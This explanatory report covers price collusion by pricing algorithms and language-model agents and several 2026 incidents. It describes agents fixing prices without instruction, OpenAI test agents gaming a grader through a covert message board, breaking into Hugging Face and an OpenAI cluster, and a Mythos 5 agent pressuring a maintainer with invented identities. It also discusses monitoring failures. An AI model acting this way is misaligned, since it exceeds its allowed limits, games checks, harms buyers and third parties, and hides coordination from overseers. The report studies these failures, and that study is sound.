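Some do, and they reach high prices much faster than the learning programs in the earlier simulations. When researchers told language-model agents only to maximize profit, several models settled well above the competitive price within a few dozen rounds. Other models in the same simulated market ended near the competitive price, or charged so much that they earned less than they would have by competing.

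A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and learns only from its own profits. A language model needs no long training in the market because it has already been trained on much of what people have written about price wars, cartels and game theory. It can also message its competitors if it has a channel to them, which makes explicit as well as tacit collusion possible.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the first experiments on this question, using GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their design and repeats part of it. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself a short plan to read in the next round. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Prices ended above the competitive level under two different instructions, but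 were much higher when the instruction stressed protecting long-run profit than when it mentioned that a lower price can sell more.

Because the agents wrote down their plans, Fish and colleagues could run a test that would be impossible with human managers. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with text about avoiding a price war, and ran them again. Prices rose, so plans to avoid price wars help keep prices high. This is better evidence than finding similar text in the agents' own plans, because the reasons a model states may not be the ones that determine its prices.

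When Garra repeated the pricing experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, prices were lower overall, but the wording of the instruction still made a significant difference. Under the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. Under the second, 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. An operator could therefore make this model overcharge instead of compete by changing a few sentences that never mention collusion.

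### When the agents can talk

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a pricing game it ran with three to eight agents. The agents bought a product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

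This is explicit collusion that no human requested. If the agents' operators were not reading the channel, the collusion would also be unmonitored, although the messages would leave a record that anyone could understand.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers also match each other's prices. The matching would be evidence of collusion only if the prices were well above the wholesale price, and Anthropic does not report how far above it they were.

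### More sellers, lower prices?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that break up tacit collusion. They used the simulated market from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study, with agents built on an open model from DeepSeek. The agents could not communicate. Two agents told to value only the current round's profit priced at the competitive level. Two agents told to value future profit as well ended up pricing 22% above that level. The gap was 36% with three such agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

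These percentages understate the overcharge in the larger markets, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, which is $1.47. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price itself. The study's demand formula gives a lower benchmark for each larger market, and the agents' prices look higher against it:

| Patient agents | Average price | Rise over the two-seller benchmark | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise over that price |
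|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The figure for five agents is also an average of the *lowest* price in the final round, so the typical price was higher. Prices fell once there were more than three sellers, as economic theory predicts, but five agents still did not price competitively. Keppo and colleagues counted collusion as sustained only if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Groups of five never met this standard in 1,000 rounds, while groups of four took 542 rounds on average and groups of two took 195.

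The result for three agents may be partly due to luck. The monopoly price for three sellers in this market is exactly $2.00, a round number that the agents might have chosen without calculating it.

Prices also rose less when the two agents differed. They rose 10% instead of 22% when one agent was patient and the other cared only about the current round. They rose 7% when one agent could not see the other's past prices, which fits the theory that tacit collusion depends on monitoring.

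Keppo and colleagues also paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program that had trained against another Q-learning program. The pair never reached sustained collusion. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. They conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely, because the Q-learning program cannot interpret the language-model agent's attempts to cooperate.

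The 8% rise was as large as the one in the pair with unequal information, which did meet the test for sustained collusion, so buyers gained nothing from the instability. The experiment also lasted only a thousand rounds, too few to show whether Q-learning programs and language models are incompatible or just need more time to learn to coordinate. When Calvano and colleagues paired their Q-learning programs with new Q-learning partners, the programs lost most of their coordination and needed tens of thousands of rounds to recover it.

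### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use agents from different AI companies, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds, without communication.

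Lee measured how much of the monopoly rent the sellers captured. Monopoly rent is the extra profit that a monopolist would earn compared with competing sellers, so this is the same scale as Calvano and colleagues' profit gain. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT earned slightly less than competing sellers would have. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices had drifted far above the monopoly level, to between $2.80 and $3.20, and driven customers away.

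Much of the difference between Lee's results and the 11% that Keppo and colleagues reported for four agents comes from how the two studies measure collusion. At $1.63, four sellers in this market would capture about 57% of the monopoly rent. This is less than Lee's Claude and Gemini agents captured, more than Lee's DeepSeek agents did, and almost the same as the 56% that Calvano and colleagues found for four Q-learning programs. Lee's study and Keppo and colleagues' study therefore both show that four language-model agents can keep prices well above the competitive level. The remaining difference between them probably reflects the models and their instructions.

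The studies differ more on whether mixing models protects buyers. Lee found no significant difference on average between mixed markets and single-model markets. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the monopoly rent, more than either model did in a single-model market. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents captured 73%, while two Claude and two DeepSeek agents captured 33%. When all four models competed, they captured 2%, and half the runs ended near the competitive price.

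The evidence that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets is only suggestive. After correction for the number of comparisons, the result is statistically significant just for the market with all four models, and on just one of Lee's two tests. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer, since prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of 100 with it.

The two studies are compatible if the effect on prices depends on how the agents differ. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and information, and each change lowered prices. When they instead paired a larger and a smaller version of a model, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. The agents in that pairing, like those in Lee's mixtures of Gemini and Claude, had the same goal and information. A competition authority therefore may not be able to rely on firms buying from different AI vendors to keep prices competitive.

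### Would the agents defend a high price?

Genuine collusion requires sellers to punish a competitor that undercuts them, but Lee's agents rarely did so once the market had settled. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a competitor undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents took advantage of this. Round after round, they charged about six cents less than Gemini agents and earned more.

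Lee attributes the high prices mainly to the agents' opening prices and to when they stopped adjusting them. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, prices settled at the opening $3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

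These agents were evidently not calculating the most profitable joint price. They also missed chances to earn more individually. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to $1.50, its profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34. However, Lee did not force any agent to cut its price that far, and the others might respond more strongly to such a cut than to the small ones agents made on their own.

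Fish and colleagues' experiment suggests why the agents don't try undercutting. A language model that has read about price wars may expect undercutting to start one, and so keep its price high even when its competitors would not retaliate. This would be spurious collusion caused by a mistaken belief instead of a lack of exploration. Agents that tested the belief would discover that undercutting is profitable, so better agents might compete harder. But they might also learn to retaliate, and then undercutting really would risk a price war.

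Using more capable models has not so far reliably prevented prices above the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and also higher than the monopoly price of $1.92. At $2.31 each seller earns only about 7% more than under competition, while at the monopoly price each would earn about 51% more.

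The way a firm connects a model to its market also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose one price per round, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high when they played each other. Other agents received only a summary of their results every 25 rounds and replied with a list of prices and how often to charge each one. When these agents played each other, prices fell towards the competitive level.

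Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that saw the full history with one that worked from summaries and could not see its competitor's prices. The first agent kept returning to a very high price after occasional brief cuts to win customers, and the second learned to stay just below that high price. Prices never settled, but both sellers stayed above cost. A test for only stable or matching prices would miss this pattern.

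Sellers of cheap goods currently have a reason to ask a model for a price every 25 rounds, the more competitive design, because asking every round costs more. That reason will weaken as models become cheaper to run.

### Rewriting the instructions

Firms increasingly let one model improve the instructions of another. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects prices. Two agents with the same instructions competed in several simulated markets. Another model then read the complete records and rewrote the instructions to increase profit, and the cycle repeated three times. Tian forbade the rewriting model from using the instructions to pass secret information between the agents.

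The baseline agents already charged more than the competitive price. After a model rewrote their instructions, total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The new instructions told agents to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid exact ties. These instructions also worked in markets the rewriting model had never seen.

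This is modest evidence that optimisation strengthens collusion, since the main improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). The set-up also resembles hub-and-spoke coordination more than independent learning, because one model saw both sellers' records and wrote the instructions for both. A software vendor that automatically tuned one set of instructions for all its clients would be in the same position. Two rivals that each tuned their own agent might get a different result.

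Instructions can also lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the agents' average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. In Garra's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning in the instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. A warning's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. Operators also have little reason to add a warning that eliminates their profit, and outsiders could hardly check whether they had.

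Garra had more success with measures that did not rely on the agents to obey. One deducted the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay, which brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the effect of the wording. Another added a randomised extra seller and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Both are easier in a simulation, where the experimenter knows the competitive price and can create a competitor at will. A regulator who wanted to charge firms for an overcharge would first have to estimate it, and would face the same difficulties economists had in the rental market.

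### Vending-machine cartels

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a longer and less controlled experiment called Vending-Bench. An agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there to fix prices.

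Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed the cartels, lies and threats on two kinds of training. One taught business skills, and the other taught the model to resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviour disappeared, which is some evidence that the training caused it.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs could no longer find the deception and power-seeking seen in those models. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since successive models usually differ in more than one part of their training. It supports the view that training to do well in business encourages collusion, but it doesn't show that this training is the only source.

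Leaving the training out may also have made Opus 4.8 a worse agent. Andon Labs reports that it earned much less than its predecessors in the single-player version of Vending-Bench. In the system card for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes it as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent. For example, it was more vulnerable to instructions that an attacker hides in the material it reads. Developers who want agents that outsiders can't cheat may therefore be tempted to restore this kind of training.

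Cartels were common again in the next model Andon Labs tested, Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The results don't show whether its training or its greater capability was responsible.

Agreements between these agents may not last. In a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An email proposing a price floor is good evidence that an agent tried to collude, but an investigator would still have to check the prices to learn whether buyers paid more.

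### When every seller runs the same model

Copies of one model can more easily settle on one price without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices independently. Lee's Gemini agents all opened at $3.00 before any had seen a competitor's price. The match came from similar behaviour on similar inputs rather than from coordination, but it gave the agents a common price to start from.

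Anthropic found the same uniformity in tasks unrelated to prices. It asked 30 agents to build a computer game together, and 18 of them independently created a working copy of the code under the name "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures.

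Identical choices can also be harmful when agents need to behave differently. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, each tried to get its own work done by flooding the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, so almost none of the agents could do their work.

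Similarity between agents can even destroy existing cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the others do, but all players earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, ruining their rewards.

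An agent profits from undercutting a shared high price only while the others still charge it. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are copies of one model, both charge $30 for a kettle, and both pick Friday as the best day to undercut. On Friday both prices drop, so neither shop wins the other's customers and the high price is gone. The similarity that helped the agents reach $30 also led them to undercut at the same time.

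The result also counts against the idea that copies will cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. Agents that reasoned this way would have expected either to both cooperate or to both defect, and so would have chosen to cooperate. One experiment can't rule out such cooperation for other models or other games, but it shows that running the same model is not enough to ensure it.

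Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and come from different companies. This variation should make simultaneous collapses less likely, but it may not lower prices, since the most collusive market in Lee's study contained two different models.

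## When have capable AI agents coordinated outside their instructions?

In the pricing and vending experiments, researchers put the agents in competition and often gave them a way to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to do so on their own. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators found similar behaviour that summer in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and on a German website. In each case the agents were working on test or training tasks, and no human had told them to work together.

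### A request for help

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To pass, an agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked on its own isolated virtual computer, but all could install software from the same internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

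On 8 July, one agent concluded after several hours that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same service and could see text it left there, so it left a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, using the service as a message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They did not submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed at once. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the agents with people cut off from their usual channels in a disaster. The agents kept confirming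 the mistaken belief to one another, so, according to Simon, their agreement grew although they had no more evidence.

Agents also began to direct each other. One sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's actions, but these conventions worked unevenly. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. A different agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

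### Acting together or acting alike?

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined it. This does not prove that they coordinated. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and all of them could read about the same opportunity, so copies with the same problem might each have decided separately to take part.

The 90% figure also comes from an unusual group of agents. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them.

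Better evidence of coordination is that some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to end their own run or make them fail their task. One agent with a very large budget left wrote that stopping early would help the team but might forfeit its own chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed. An agent pursuing only its own task would have had little reason to do this. However, volunteers often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers expected to fail anyway. Even the agent with the large budget reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

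This was explicit coordination, since the agents negotiated it in messages that people could later read. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. They had no comparison group of agents without a message board, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, but expects teamwork to help more in a real attack, where speed matters and one agent's discovery can complete another's.

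Some agents refused to join. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and stayed out. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. They searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one. This is a bad sign for safety plans that rely on AI systems to report each other, although nobody had asked these agents to report anything.

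### Ten weeks of signs

The July message board was not the first. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of signs that began in May, during training runs:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
| About 26 May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
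| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy activity caused an outage | Security staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Agents created a new board | OpenAI had just resumed its cybersecurity tests |
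| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |

The first note came 60 days before the break-in and 68 days before OpenAI detected what was happening. The main failure was communication. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had connected the activity to an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know the board existed or understand why agents talking to each other mattered. They fixed the security hole and allowed the tests to restart.

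OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. But they are easier to recognise in hindsight, and a timeline of one incident cannot show how often similar signs appear without an incident following.

The July activity was unmonitored coordination in the sense used here, because no responsible human had authorised it or was watching the board. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favours the current monitor, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

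### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI partly blames reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. When OpenAI re-examined a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had then reinforced them.

Many of the tasks also gave the agents no honest way to succeed. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that being stuck mattered, but it doesn't show how. Agents may have looked for help because they had no other option, or they may have worked for longer and so had more time to find the board. OpenAI found that the incident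 was driven mainly by agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, where they delegate work and send messages through an approved tool. It believes the agents carried this habit over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI found, using its chain-of-thought monitors, that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, increased during a training run that contributed to the main model.

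Another explanation fits the rise equally well. According to the technical report, the model was trained while the earlier message board was in use. If agents that used the board passed more tasks, training would have rewarded them for using it, whether or not they had learned to work in teams. In that case, a developer could change team training to make agents more careful about whom they work with, but any unintended channel open during training could teach the habit again.

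Once agents were talking, they also took on each other's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that admitted the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

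Even so, peer influence may have been a minor reason for most agents to join. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. By the model's count, 97 agents mentioned an interest in the grader, but only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 a wish to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and the agents' stated reasons may not have driven their behaviour. The agents got the idea and the means from the board, but if the figures are roughly right, most joined because they expected the attack to help with their own problem.

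All four explanations come from looking back at one incident. Testing them would require training similar models with one of the causes removed, for example without team training or without impossible tasks.

### An unreleased model with its safeguards off

The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later tests, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The incident therefore shows what such agents can do and sometimes do, but it gives a poor estimate of how often released products would do it.

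The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They did not examine the training runs in May or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the account of those events relies on what OpenAI said. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report and allowed it to include no more than thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

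Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their judgement calls in drafting the report reflected a worry that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

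The basic numbers are more reliable than the descriptions of motives. The investigators had a copy of the main message board and traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts were incomplete, so they captured a little over 90% of that activity.

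### Messages on public websites

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on the open web. In September 2026, Reuters reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The agents had been trading answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident.

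A timeline by Willison, a software developer, shows that agents began posting links on the wiki on 24 May. A human moderator removed the links as spam on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator saw the activity almost three months before the researchers identified it, but had little reason to suspect that thousands of messages from AI agents would follow.

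The edits carried more than 3,700 names, but agents chose their own names, so nobody knows how many agents took part. Simon also cautions that the wiki and Hugging Face incidents are not independent evidence, because both involved agents from the same company's development process. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had since found several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages and shared data.

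A case involving another company's model is more useful for judging whether the problem is specific to OpenAI. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described one in its *Incident Report*. AISI had run a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

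In the most serious case, a single Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The coordination between agents was more modest. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them.

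Later agents used what an earlier one had left, but AISI's public summary does not describe the agents dividing up work or reaching a result that one agent could not have reached alone. The offer to collaborate shows that an agent tried to coordinate, but the evidence that agents adjusted to each other is much weaker than in the OpenAI incident.

The AISI case partly supports OpenAI's explanation that impossible tasks were a cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had specifically told them not to use it to contact people. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and it could not tell to what extent the agents thought the scenario was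 fictional.

AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. However, the alert came from a general security alarm, which one agent set off by trying to disguise its internet traffic. The alarm might not have gone off if the agents had only exchanged messages on GitHub.

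### How much of Moltbook was people?

Months before these incidents, many people thought AI agents were organising themselves on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026 and was supposed to admit only AI agents. Within days, accounts there had founded a religion based on crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and discussed inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

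People did much of this. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent. The site's agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, and a person who prompts an agent by hand breaks that rhythm. To estimate how much of the activity was autonomous, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and less regular accounts score higher.

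Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six widely spread themes that Li traced, such as the religion, had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, had written 32% of all comments, though their share collapsed after the site intervened. An outsider counting comments could have mistaken these four accounts for many agents acting together.

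The 15.3% figure is probably too low. Each time a Moltbook agent wakes, it decides whether to post. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time would score about 0.7, so it would count as unclear even if no person ever intervened.

As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, but 36.9% of accounts overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. An agent with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap would score more than 1.4 and count as human-influenced unless the long gap is left out. The evidence that people started the famous episodes is therefore stronger than the estimate of how many accounts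 they controlled.

Even agents that posted on schedule were following people's plans to some extent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners wrote files setting an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting and voting patterns changed overnight when the site changed its fixed rules for agents, but that agents largely ignored softer guidance.

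The agents also showed little real cooperation. Li found that agents almost never returned a comment from another agent. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which cooperative tasks on Moltbook succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

Moltbook gave its agents an open channel and encouraged them to use it, yet they coordinated far less than the agents OpenAI had tried to isolate. One likely reason is that most Moltbook agents had nothing to gain from each other. *Form Without Function* limits its conclusion to agents without real goals or lasting memory. The agents on OpenAI's message board had a hard task, a large budget and peers with the same problem. They also ran on newer models, and OpenAI had trained some of its agents to work in teams. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered most.

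## How much do the market cases say about more capable agents?

The argument that pricing software foreshadows trouble with advanced AI agents combines three claims:

1. Coordination can arise without anyone agreeing to it or intending it.
2. Outsiders notice it late.
3. More capable agents would coordinate against their own operators.

The market cases are fairly good evidence for the claim about late discovery and some evidence for the claim about unintended coordination. They provide almost no direct evidence about agents working against their operators, which is the claim that matters most for AI safety.

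The table compares the three markets with the largest of the 2026 incidents. For the markets, it describes how any coordination would have worked, since none of the studies establishes whether it took place.

| | German fuel | US rents | Search ads | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinated | Neighbouring petrol stations | Landlords using the same program | Advertisers using the same agency | About 1,200 agents with separate tasks |
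| Through what | Public prices, or perhaps a shared vendor | RealPage's software | The agency's bids | An improvised message board |
| Who benefited | Station owners | Landlords | Advertisers, including some outside the agency | Nobody, since the agents' scores did not improve |
| Who paid | Drivers | Renters | The search engine | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Who could see it | Anyone could see prices, but only the industry knew who used which software | RealPage and, in part, the landlords | The agency, and the search engine if it analysed the bids | OpenAI's staff, who saw separate pieces of it |
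| What made it stable | Rivals quickly matched price cuts | Managers accepted most recommendations | One agency controlled both bids | Agents shared a problem, and their notes outlasted them |

The agents' coordination was much less durable than any in the market cases, where pricing programs can run for years. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, partly because many agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs.

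### Coordination that nobody planned

The German petrol stations are the most relevant market for this claim, because their programs may have adjusted to each other through prices alone. The landlords worked through RealPage and the advertisers through an ad agency. Either company could have planned the coordination without its clients knowing, so those cases show at most that competitors can coordinate without talking to each other.

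A third party may have been involved in the petrol station case too. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. This weakens the German case as evidence that separate programs reached high prices independently, though it doesn't establish that neighbouring stations both used the software or that a2i aligned their prices.

High margins may not reflect any coordination. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows in an economic model that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing.

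Stronger evidence comes from experiments, where researchers know what they told the programs to do. Q-learning programs and language-model agents have both reached high prices with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. OpenAI's agents coordinated outside a simulation without any human intending it, but they agreed on it in writing, so their case doesn't show coordination without communication. Unlike the experiments, the market cases show that real firms buy pricing software, leave it running and keep the profits.

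### Who noticed, and when

In every market, outsiders were slow to spot possible coordination, and they still disagree about whether it took place. They lacked the data on costs, the code and the client lists that would have helped them tell.

RealPage insiders knew more than outsiders about the software's effect on rents, and the company made little effort to hide the idea that it pushed them up. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) recounts that when a RealPage executive was asked about the software's role in Nashville's 14.5% rent increase, he or she replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." A vendor has reason to exaggerate, though, and even the Council of Economic Advisers' high estimate put the cost of coordination at only 4% of rent.

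The OpenAI incident extends the claim to operators as well as outsiders, because OpenAI took weeks to understand messages passing through its own systems.

These cases can't show how long coordination usually goes unnoticed, because nobody writes about coordination that stays hidden, and cases that an operator stops on the first day seldom become well known.

### Programs that served their operators

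In all three markets, the coordination served the operators and harmed someone else. Petrol stations, landlords and advertisers wanted more profit, and their software or agency delivered it. Ana has no complaint about a program that sells kettles at $30. If a program raises its operator's profit at customers' expense, that is not evidence that it would work against its operator, and one could even count it as evidence of obedience.

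The commercial pressures also differ. A firm keeps software that raises its profit, so profitable coordination between pricing algorithms can spread and last without anyone understanding it. The same pressure would discourage agents from coordinating against the firm that uses them, at least where the firm notices, because it would switch them off or change supplier.

Pricing programs also have very few ways to misbehave. A program that can only choose a price can't recruit other programs, conceal its work or break into a computer. Even decades of market data could not show whether a more capable agent would do these things if it had the chance.

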